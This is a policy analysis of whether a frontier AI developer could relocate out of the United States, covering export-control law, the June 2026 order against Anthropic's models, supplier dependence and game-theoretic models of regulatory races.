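1. The company would have to take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, including model weights.
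2. The president can block those transfers under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), without a vote in Congress.
3. The company could not hide the move.
4. A company that abandoned its American assets would fall behind its competitors.
5. The government would want to stop it.

A secret move is implausible because of its scale. Redwood Research points out that smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, while a frontier developer would have to move millions. Hundreds or thousands of employees would know about the plan, and any bank, shipping company or cloud provider that helped would risk prosecution too.

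The company might instead abandon its American chips and buy new ones abroad. But foreign chipmakers rely on American equipment and software, so the US government can threaten to cut off their supply. This worked in May 2020, when the export-control agency BIS extended its rules to foreign-made chips for the Chinese company Huawei, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. A developer under sanctions would also struggle to pay its staff, since practically every large international bank wants to keep doing business in the United States.

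The premise about political will is a forecast. Redwood Research compares the likely shock of a developer leaving to that of Lockheed Martin, the American arms manufacturer, announcing a move to Canada. It also cites the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which treats AI dominance as a matter of national security. The current administration has allowed many chip exports, but American companies profit from those. The government can also stop exports later, whereas it could not easily make a developer come back.

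Redwood Research concludes that frontier companies can't gain bargaining power by threatening to leave the country. It adds that stopping a company from leaving is much easier than nationalising it, which would need Congress's consent.

### What the law allows

Taking an item out of the country counts as an export under the EAR even if nobody sells it, so Redwood Research is right that the rules can cover a developer moving its own chips. But there is no standing ban on such moves. BIS does not currently enforce its licence requirement on most shipments of advanced chips to close allies, and a developer could probably send some to Germany today. To stop the shipment, BIS would have to write a new rule or send the developer an "is informed" letter, which requires one company to get a licence for a particular item.

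Courts would have limited power to review these decisions. The Export Control Reform Act, which authorizes the EAR, exempts them from the law normally used to challenge federal agencies. A company could still argue that BIS had exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution.

Copying weights to a server in Vienna would probably also be an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers direct access to weights a probable release of technology. But no general control on weights is in force, because the Trump administration abandoned the diffusion rule that introduced one, so BIS would need to name the models in a letter or create a new control. Published software falls outside the EAR, so a departing developer could post its weights online before BIS acted, but then all its competitors could use them too.

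The encryption lawsuits of the 1990s did not settle whether the government can control intangible code, although Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* treats them as having established that it can. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a federal appeals panel held in 1999 that the controls on encryption source code violated the First Amendment. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. A developer could build on the panel's reasoning to challenge controls on model weights, although people don't read weights to exchange ideas, as programmers do with source code.

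The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president freeze property and block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest, but only after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. A developer's departure would be an American company's own decision, so the president would have to identify a foreign danger, such as an adversary getting hold of the models. Courts rarely second-guess such declarations. A foreign interest would be easy to find at Anthropic, because the Emirati fund MGX is an investor.

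The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorise tariffs. Redwood Research argues that stopping a developer from leaving is different, because tariffs are taxes and this would be an outright restriction. This is a good argument, since the act expressly lists blocking and prohibiting transactions among the president's powers.

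The post is less convincing when it includes model weights among the things IEEPA could stop. The Berman Amendment bars the president from using IEEPA to restrict exports of information or "informational materials", even indirectly. In 2020 federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked President Trump's restrictions on TikTok partly on this ground. It is unsettled whether model weights are informational material, and the amendment doesn't exempt some material that other export laws already control. The exception doesn't protect chips or bank balances. The government would therefore do better to rely on the EAR for weights and on IEEPA for money.

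Neither law stops an employee from leaving the country. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Greenberg Traurig's *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5* warns that this can extend to contractors and to staff who use a controlled model indirectly through internal tools. The deemed-export rule exempts US citizens and permanent residents, but they too need a licence to take controlled technology abroad.

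The US government can restrict what Americans do after they leave the country, at least in some fields. In October 2022 BIS barred them from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence, and American engineers at several Chinese companies stopped work. Restricting Americans at a London laboratory in the same way would require a much broader reading of the statute, which limits such controls to purposes like weapons and foreign military intelligence.

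Tax law adds an obstacle that Redwood Research leaves out. If an American company creates a foreign parent and the company's old shareholders hold at least 80% of the parent's shares, the United States generally taxes the parent as an American company. The main exception is for groups with at least a quarter of their staff, assets and income in the new country.

### The order of June 2026

The Commerce Department used these powers on 12 June 2026, when it sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any destination or releasing it to any foreign person, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Graylin and Rosenwasser note in an essay for Lawfare, a national-security law publication, that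 this was the first American export control on an AI model rather than on chips.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, that evening.

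Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak that got around Fable 5's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. It argued that the technique had revealed only minor software flaws, which other companies' models could also find. It complied anyway and sent staff to Washington to negotiate. Semafor pointed out that, with a share sale approaching, Anthropic also had to persuade investors that it could keep its main products on the market.

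The government backed down in two steps. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June the government let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again and restored access for Anthropic's foreign staff. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releasing future models. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* reports that the company also promised to give the government access to models before release.

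The episode supports the premise that the executive can act alone. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that such letters do not need the sign-off from other departments that licence applications get, according to S&P Global (2026). He added that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate before releasing a model. Congress had no part in the decision. The models were already offline when two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick which laws he was relying on and whether he had skipped a required notice process (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026).

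The government's legal case was much weaker than its practical power. Lutnick relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but restricted foreigners from every country. Harvard Law Review also doubts that answering a foreigner's prompt releases any technology, because the user never sees the weights or the code. The government could reply that foreign laboratories can train their own models on huge numbers of answers, a method called distillation. But under the EAR, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though an expert might reconstruct its source code.

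A lawsuit filed on 23 June made similar arguments. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the court had little reason to rule on those arguments.

These doubts would not help a developer that wanted to leave, because they mostly concern customers who send prompts, and a relocating company would have to transfer the weights. The June order also left several parts of Redwood Research's argument untested, because Anthropic was not trying to relocate and the government did not freeze its money or stop it from moving chips.

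### Austria's proposal

In late June, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, asked the EU to explore bringing Anthropic to Europe. He wrote to the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, that the Union could offer legal certainty, market access and capital, according to The Express Tribune's *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026). He did not explain how the company would move and acknowledged that people would doubt it was possible.

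Anthropic would have needed an American licence to send Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to Vienna while the order was in force. Even after a move, it would have depended on American chips and on American cloud companies, which supply about 70% of Europe's cloud market, as the business consultant Toma (2026) argues in *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*. Pröll was offering a refuge from American politics, but the American government could still have put pressure on the company through its suppliers.

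The Commerce Department lifted the controls within days, which removed the immediate reason for the proposal. As of December, neither the EU nor Anthropic appears to have announced any steps to carry it out. In its October prospectus, Anthropic still described itself as a Delaware corporation with its main offices in San Francisco.

Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that Europeans should not see the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against them. That is probably right, since the order applied to every foreign country. But this would not have helped a European hospital or bank that lost the model, and European governments may still want a frontier developer of their own.

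### Researchers, money and suppliers

Even without legal barriers, a developer would find it hard to leave the people and companies it works with. MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute, studied researchers who had papers at the 2022 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. American institutions employed 42% of the top fifth of these researchers and 57% of the top 2%.

This concentration depends on immigration. Among top-fifth researchers at American institutions, slightly more earned their first degree in China than in the United States. Many have since become permanent residents or citizens, so a deemed-export order would not cover them. Others could lose access to their employer's best model overnight, as Anthropic's foreign staff did in June. Making work visas much harder to get could push researchers abroad even as the government tries to keep the technology at home.

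Anthropic's prospectus shows most clearly what a developer would leave behind. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, thezvi reports, and $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. The San Francisco address on the filing is a rented mailbox, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, so it is little evidence of where those employees work.

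Its long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, come to $900.9 billion. CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* lists what it owes the three largest American cloud companies over the next seven to ten years, while the Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes, gives the amounts payable however little Anthropic uses:

| Supplier | Total commitment | Payable regardless of use | Investment in Anthropic |
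|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | $110 billion | At least $13 billion, with up to $20 billion more agreed |
| Google | About $114.5 billion | $111 billion | Up to $40 billion committed |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | $31 billion | Up to $5 billion, announced in November 2025 |

The amounts Anthropic must pay regardless of use total $252 billion, nearly twice its cash. If it left for Europe and stopped using these companies' American data centres, it would have to keep paying for them or renegotiate with some of its largest investors. Some of the contracts might let it use the same companies' servers in Europe, but it would still depend on American suppliers.

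Anthropic also names its reliance on TSMC's factories in Taiwan as a risk, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Moving to Vienna would not reduce that risk, and would increase it if the US government pressed TSMC to stop supplying the company.

Anthropic's outside shareholders would have little say in a move. Its seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the ordinary votes through a single special share, so they could win a vote on becoming a foreign company. But under Delaware law the board would normally have to approve the conversion first, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors.

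Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the government could do something like the June order again, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, so losing the government as a customer would hurt it far less than losing permission to sell to everyone else. Anthropic also mentions selective enforcement and visa decisions affecting its staff, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*. These warnings are weak evidence that it would like to leave, because a prospectus lists almost anything that could go wrong, and this one has 88 risk factors.

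### China and Manus

China has already had to decide what to do about a prominent AI company that left. Manus, which a team in China launched in March 2025, makes an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research and web design. It built the agent on other companies' models, so it is not a frontier developer. In mid-2025 it moved its headquarters and about 40 core technical staff to Singapore and laid off most of its other employees in China. That December, Meta agreed to buy it, reportedly for more than $2 billion.

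In January 2026 China's commerce ministry announced a review of whether the sale complied with rules on technology exports and overseas investment. The Financial Times reported in March that the authorities had barred two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China during the review. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to undo it.

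The Manus case shows that a small company can move its staff and headquarters before its home government reacts. Beijing apparently did nothing to stop the move and intervened only when an American buyer appeared. The case also shows that a government can still put pressure on a company after it leaves, as long as its founders travel home or its technology originated there.

An American president would find the exit ban harder to copy. Chinese officials can stop people from leaving without charging them with a crime. The US Supreme Court has recognised a right to travel abroad, although it has let the government revoke a passport on national-security grounds. The blocked sale has a closer American equivalent in the president's power to stop foreign takeovers that threaten national security.

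### Gradual exits, allies and new companies

Redwood Research is least convincing when it predicts a backlash even if a developer moves its staff and data centres slowly. Companies routinely open foreign offices, and a slow move may never involve a single announcement that would provoke a backlash. Google already runs its main AI laboratory, DeepMind, from London, and OpenAI's partners are building it a large data centre in Abu Dhabi.

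Suppose a developer starts with 5,300 employees, all in the United States, and grows by 50% a year. If it hires 60% of its new staff abroad, after three years it will have about 17,900 employees, 42% of them outside the country. It will have done this without relocating anyone or giving officials an obvious moment to object.

This would move expertise out of the country, but the company's models might stay behind, and it might depend on American suppliers as before. A letter like the one in June could still cut off the London office from the newest weights. The office would let the company escape US control only if it could train its own models on chips that the US government couldn't withhold. That would take years to arrange and would be much easier to notice.

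The US government would find it harder to portray a move to an allied country as a security threat. Redwood Research suggests that Washington could limit the diplomatic damage by prosecuting only the company's leaders and cutting the company off from selected American services. It notes that the United States has used sanctions to make European companies stop trading with Iran, despite European objections. But allies also have leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so a serious dispute with the EU could hurt American developers too. Washington might also decide that a developer in Britain, with which it shares intelligence, was not worth a dispute.

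Founders can resign and start again abroad, as Redwood Research concedes. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and released their first Claude model to the public in March 2023, but they had backing from American investors and cloud companies. Three researchers from Meta and DeepMind founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has also started a company there and raised about $1 billion in early 2026. Neither Paris company has caught up with the leading American developers, though LeCun is pursuing a different kind of model.

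A founder who leaves this way can take general knowledge but not the old company's weights or trade secrets. The new company would have lighter obligations at first only because it had no powerful model yet. To catch up, it would need about as much compute as its competitors, and the US government could restrict its access to chips.

### A government that wants the company gone

The premise about political will seems to fail if the government dislikes the developer. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later boasted that his department had kicked Anthropic out of its building "forever" (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*).

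Yet the same administration imposed the June controls to keep Anthropic's models away from foreigners. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reported speculation that the government had singled out Anthropic because of the earlier dispute. Kessler told Congress that the government based the decision on an assessment of the risks. The letter, which the law professor Alan Rozenshtein called "standardless" in Lawfare, makes it hard for an outsider to tell which explanation is right. Either way, hostility to Anthropic did not make the government willing to let the company's technology leave the country.

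A hostile government might well be glad to see the founders leave if the weights and chips stayed behind. Even without deciding to expel a company, it could damage the company so badly that its researchers left one by one. Redwood Research's argument does not rule out such individual departures, but they would leave the company with little to move.

### Why European start-ups do move

Smaller European companies leave their home countries fairly often. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness for the European Commission counted 147 private start-ups worth more than $1 billion that were founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021. Forty of them, or 27%, had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States.

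AI regulation cannot explain these moves, because the EU did not adopt the AI Act until 2024. Draghi mainly blamed a shortage of venture capital. Funds in the EU raised only 5% of the world's total, compared with 52% in the United States, so growing companies often had to look for American investors. He also blamed the difficulty of expanding across European countries with different rules. A software company in Lisbon may find it easier to reach a large market by moving to New York than by opening offices across the EU.

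Many start-ups make the legal part of the move through a "Delaware flip". Shareholders exchange their shares in the European company for shares in a new Delaware parent, while the engineers stay where they are. Y Combinator does not invest directly in European companies and asks them to form a parent in a country it accepts, such as the United States. The founders can move to San Francisco later, when they need to be near customers or investors.

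The greater supply of capital and larger market that attract start-ups to the United States also keep frontier developers there. A European start-up with 20 employees and rented servers leaves little behind when it moves, and European governments rarely try to stop a small software company from leaving, beyond taxing some of its unrealised gains.

Better access to funding at home can keep a company from leaving. Mistral kept its headquarters in Paris and raised €1.7 billion in 2025, with ASML as the lead investor.

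## Whether governments lower their rules to attract developers

A frontier developer would find it very hard to leave the United States, and moving seldom frees a company from laws that apply to its sales. Governments may still weaken their rules if they believe developers would otherwise leave. In a race to the bottom, governments keep lowering their rules to attract or keep business, until all have weaker rules than each would prefer. This is more likely when a government can gain a lot by undercutting its neighbours.

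### A game between two governments

Suppose two governments, A and B, each choose a strict or a lax safety rule for frontier developers. The illustrative payoffs below combine jobs, tax revenue and protection from harm, with A's listed first.

| Choices | Place-based rule | Market-access rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both strict | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A lax, B strict | 4, 1 | 2, 2.5 |
| A strict, B lax | 1, 4 | 2.5, 2 |
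| Both lax | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Under a place-based rule, developers in the strict country move to the lax one. If country B is strict, country A gets 4 by going lax and 3 by staying strict. If B is lax, A gets 2 by going lax and 1 by staying strict. A therefore does better by going lax whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries go lax and get 2, although both would have got 3 by staying strict.

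Under a market-access rule, A attracts no developers by being lax, because they must still follow B's rule to sell in B. A gives up protection for its own residents and gets 2. B gets 2.5 instead of 3, because some of the harm from A's less careful products crosses the border. Each government now does better by being strict, whatever the other does.

In the first version, governments race to lower their rules only if developers can escape a rule by moving and save more than the move costs, and if officials value the incoming business more than the protection they give up. The second version drops only the assumption that moving helps developers, and the race no longer occurs.

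Most real rules fall in between. Let *m* be the leakage, the share of the regulated activity that moves because of the rule, and suppose the payoffs change in proportion to it. A lax government facing a strict one then gets 2 + 2*m*, and the strict one gets 2.5 − 1.5*m*. Whatever the other does, each government does best with strict rules if *m* is below one third and with lax rules if *m* is above one half. Between those values, each does best by copying the other, so a false rumour that one government will loosen its rules could lead both to loosen them.

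The game also assumes that governments choose only once. If they can revise their rules every year, a government that undercuts a strict neighbour gains 1 in the first year but loses 1 in every later year, once the neighbour has relaxed its rules too. Undercutting is then worthwhile only for a government that values a gain next year at less than half of the same gain today, as a governor facing an election might.

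### Competition for capital

Economists studied this problem in local taxation long before AI. Zodrow and Mieszkowski (1986), in *Pigou, Tiebout, Property Taxation, and the Underprovision of Local Public Goods*, modelled a country of competing local governments that pay for public services with a property tax on mobile capital. Each government expects a higher tax to drive capital away, so it taxes and spends too little. The country's total stock of capital is fixed, so when every government cuts its tax, none attracts more capital. A head tax, which charges every resident the same amount, would avoid the problem because nobody can escape it by moving capital. A rule on data centres resembles the property tax, while a rule on sales is closer to the head tax, since customers mostly stay where they are.

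Competition can also produce the right rules. *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (Oates and Schwab, 1988) models local officials who set both a tax on capital and an environmental standard. A laxer standard attracts capital, which raises local wages, but it also makes the air dirtier. If the workers are all alike and decide by majority vote, they choose no tax on capital and the standard that is best for society, because they both earn the higher wages and breathe the dirtier air.

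This result holds only if the pollution stays local. The noise and water use of a data centre roughly meet that condition, but a catastrophe caused by a frontier model would not. Suppose a state with 4% of the country's population would suffer 4% of the harm and receive all the jobs. Its voters could rationally accept up to $25 of expected national harm for every dollar of local benefit. Oates and Schwab's argument therefore supports letting states decide on data-centre permits much more than it supports letting them regulate catastrophic risk.

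### Evidence from taxes, pollution and shipping

Corporate tax is the clearest case of governments lowering their rates in response to one another. The average global statutory rate fell from about 40% in 1980 to about 23% in the early 2020s. In a 2008 study of 21 rich countries, Michael Devereux, Ben Lockwood and Michela Redoano estimated that a country cut its rate by about 0.7 percentage points when the others cut theirs by one point on average. The effect appeared among countries that let capital move freely, as the theory predicts. But corporate tax revenue did not collapse, partly because governments removed deductions as they lowered rates.

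Companies respond to differences in tax rates. Ruud de Mooij and Sjef Ederveen compared 25 studies in 2003 and found that cutting a country's tax rate by one percentage point raised foreign direct investment by about 3.3% on average. Companies can move profits more easily than factories because they can shift profits through their accounts. Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that multinationals moved 36% of their foreign profits to tax havens in 2015.

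Environmental rules have driven some factories away, but much less dramatically. The American Clean Air Act imposed stricter requirements on counties with dirty air. Michael Greenstone estimated in 2002 that, compared with cleaner counties, those counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries between 1972 and 1987. Some of those jobs moved to the cleaner counties, so the national loss was smaller. Rema Hanna found in 2010 that the act led affected American multinationals to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%.

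A factory that moves to a place with laxer rules is evidence of leakage, but a race to the bottom also requires governments to respond by weakening their rules. David Konisky (2007) tested for this in American states' enforcement of environmental law. States did respond to the states they competed with for investment, but they matched stricter enforcement as well as weaker enforcement. Ronald Davies and Krishna Vadlamannati (2013) reported that countries competed on labour standards more by enforcing their laws weakly than by rewriting them. A government that wanted to keep an AI developer might likewise leave its statute unchanged and scrutinise the developer less, which outsiders would find harder to notice.

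Shipowners can change the law that governs a ship by registering it in another country. Open registries, which accept foreign owners, had about a fifth of the world's tonnage in 1970. Today more than 70% of shipping capacity sails under a flag other than that of the owner's country. Traditional maritime countries lowered their rules in response. Norway, for example, opened a second register in 1987 that let owners hire foreign crews at the wages of the crews' home countries, and many ships returned.

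Port inspections stopped this from becoming a race all the way to the bottom. Since 1982, western European countries have coordinated inspections of visiting ships under any flag, and they can detain unsafe ones. The flag still determines much of the law on board, but a ship unloading in Rotterdam has to meet the port's safety standards. The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre called the result a "race to the middle", because the larger open registries raised their standards to keep their ships from being detained.

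Across these cases, companies move most readily when the move is mostly paperwork. Reincorporating a developer resembles registering a ship abroad, while moving a training cluster is more like moving a factory. The estimated compliance costs for frontier developers are also far smaller than the tax differences that move investment. We should therefore expect current AI safety laws to drive little development elsewhere, although a law that delayed training could drive away much more.

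### When strict rules spread

Rules can also become stricter as governments compete. In his 1995 book *Trading Up*, the political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's rules on car emissions. Federal law let California set stricter limits than the national ones and later let other states adopt them. Carmakers built cleaner cars to sell in California, and in 1990 Congress raised the national standard to roughly California's level. German carmakers that already met American limits supported strict rules in Europe, since those rules would hurt their less prepared rivals.

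The effect requires a market that companies don't want to lose and a rule that applies to the product wherever it is made. It goes further than the Brussels effect because other governments also adopt the rule. Companies that have already paid to comply stop opposing the rule elsewhere, so legislators there can pass it more easily.

A national government can override a state's rules. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions that revoked California's permission to enforce several of its newer vehicle rules. Congress could similarly preempt the state's AI laws.

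### AI laws in 2025 and 2026

Several decisions look like attempts to attract developers by lowering rules. The European Union postponed the AI Act's main duties on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and gave AI built into regulated products until August 2028. Britain still has no frontier-AI bill. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 the president instead ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a lighter law, and an AI bill in Utah failed after the White House opposed it.

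Over the same period, California, New York and Illinois enacted their first frontier-safety laws. Each law followed the one before, and Illinois went beyond the other two by requiring an annual outside audit. California acted first even though it has the most headquarters and researchers to lose, which suggests that fear of relocation did not dominate state politics.

The details give the relocation model some support, though. California dropped outside audits from SB 53 while the bill was in the legislature. New York dropped them too, and cut its maximum fines by 90%. Illinois has few frontier developers, so it risked less by requiring audits. The three laws are so similar that DeSombre's race to the middle describes them better than a race in either direction.

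The European postponement is weaker evidence of a race than it looks. The high-risk duties don't depend on where the provider is based, so postponing them gives a developer no reason to move to Europe. When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it mainly argued that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. It also wanted to reduce burdens on European businesses. The duties on frontier models, which matter most to the companies that could threaten to leave, stayed on schedule.

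### Fear of relocation and fear of China

Legislators who fear that a local developer will move to a laxer jurisdiction need a different remedy from those who fear that it will stay, slow down and lose to a Chinese competitor. Applying a safety rule to sales removes most of the reason to relocate, but it does nothing to slow a Chinese developer with no American customers.

Officials have usually given reasons that fit one fear better than the other:

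| Decision | Main stated reasons | Fear |
|---|---|---|
| Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047 | Poorly chosen thresholds; before the veto, a wish to keep California's lead | Partly relocation |
| President Trump's order of January 2025 | American technological leadership | Losing to foreign rivals |
| British delay in introducing a bill | A more comprehensive bill later; concern about investment | Partly relocation |
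| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | A common standard with California while Washington did not act | Neither |
| President Trump's order of December 2025 | A race with adversaries; the cost of 50 sets of rules | Losing to foreign rivals |
| EU postponement of 2026 | Missing standards; burdens on business | Mostly neither |

Officials choose reasons that sound good, and competing with China is easier to defend in public than pleasing a donor. The pattern is still plausible, because governors and British ministers can lose a company to another state or country, while the US federal government has much stronger powers to stop one from leaving. Senator Ted Cruz announced a 2025 hearing by arguing that the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

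*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article, collects many such statements, which show how easily the two fears are confused. Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 that American developers might be "forced to relocate overseas", but it was warning about a shortage of electricity. OpenAI used the phrase "regulatory arbitrage" in its submission that month. Abiri reads this as a warning that development would move to places with less oversight, but OpenAI was complaining that China would benefit while individual American states burdened American companies. OpenAI did make the relocation argument in Britain, where it told the government that companies choose where to train partly by how easy it is to comply.

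Abiri also cites a survey by Tech Nation, a British start-up network, in which 43% of founders were considering moving their headquarters abroad. Tech Nation linked the departures to shortages of growth capital and skilled staff, so a weaker safety bill might not keep those founders at home.

### Races in which nobody moves

The fear of China resembles the situation in a different family of models, where developers compete to finish first and caution slows them down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's enmity, *e*, measures how bad a rival's success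 would be for that team. At 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is enmity and *n* is the number of teams. With two teams, and µ and enmity both at 1, the safety level is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams raise it to 80%. If the two teams' enmity falls to 0.5, both take full precautions and the chance of disaster is zero.

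In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this race becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. With two teams and full enmity, publishing everyone's capability raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, because a leader who knows that a rival is close behind cuts corners. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms and finds that hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep holding back. The results are compatible because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model make a single choice and cannot agree to slow down. Firms that race for years can hold back as long as their rival does, but they need to see what the rival is doing.

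*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models when regulation would improve such a race. In the model, a safe developer gives up some of its payoff and advances one step per round. An unsafe developer gives up nothing and advances *s* steps (1.5 in the main example), but risks a setback that destroys its winnings. If the final prize is close and large, the results depend mostly on *s* and on *p*, the probability of a setback for a developer that is always unsafe.

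When every developer cuts corners, the prize arrives 1.5 times as fast, but each developer has a probability *p* of losing its winnings. On average, this is worse for them than all working safely if 1.5 × (1 − *p*) is below 1, so if *p* is above 33%. But a developer that cuts corners against a safe rival takes the whole prize instead of half, so developers that imitate whoever is doing best will keep cutting corners until *p* passes 78%. Between 33% and 78%, regulation would make the developers better off. Above 78% they choose safety anyway, and below 33% Han and colleagues find that forcing them to be safe would reduce the developers' welfare.

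The general formulas for the two boundaries are 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*). If a rule slowed development only slightly, so that unsafe work was 5% faster (*s* = 1.05), regulation would help for any setback risk between about 5% and 68%. Safety rules that cause little delay are therefore worth imposing over a much wider range of risks than the main example suggests. The main model includes only harm to the developer that worked unsafely. Han and colleagues get similar results when competitors share the setback, but harm to the rest of the public would be a further reason to regulate.

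These models make very different assumptions about movement and the cost of safety:

| Model | What can move | Cost of a stricter rule or more safety |
|---|---|---|
| Zodrow and Mieszkowski | Capital, freely | No safety rule; a tax drives capital away |
| Oates and Schwab | Capital, freely; workers stay | Less capital, so lower local wages |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Nothing | A lower chance of finishing first |
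| Han and colleagues | Nothing | Money and speed |

Neither AI race model includes a government that competes for companies, so neither can predict whether developers will relocate. They show that developers can have strong reasons to neglect safety even when none of them relocates.

A little experimental evidence comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), in which paired volunteers repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step per round, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each unsafe choice raised a player's risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' general attitude to risk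 would matter, but the data supported neither prediction.

The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players mostly reacted to each other. In the fullest analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were roughly 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made one. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. These findings are exploratory and come from people playing for small stakes, whereas a government has advisers and months to decide. Still, they fit the worry that officials respond more to a rival's apparent recklessness than to the danger itself.

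### Abiri's attack on the case for deregulation

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He argues that if every country acts on this belief, all of them lose protection and none gains a lasting advantage. The payoffs resemble those in the place-based game, but here countries are tempted to loosen their rules to get ahead of a rival country, whether or not any company moves.

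The industry's argument has some merit. An American safety law slows American developers but doesn't apply to many Chinese ones. If AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, a lead of a few months could grow. A larger lead would also give the leading country more room to be careful. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this point. When capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a team whose lead shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1 lowers its safety level from 0.4 to 0.1. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Congress in 2023 that AI posed grave threats to national security within two or three years, but that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries.

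Abiri answers that the case holds only if the lead lasts, safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and the security gained outweighs the new dangers.

On the first, he cites figures from Stanford's AI Index. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on a public chatbot ranking fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The lead shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China. He attributes the convergence to falling costs, openly released models and researchers who change jobs.

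These figures end in early 2025, and some of them overstate the convergence. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 in a year, but by then both countries' best models were so close to the maximum score that the test couldn't measure a lead. If rivals catch up quickly, a lead is less valuable, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model the leader is least careful when the race is close.

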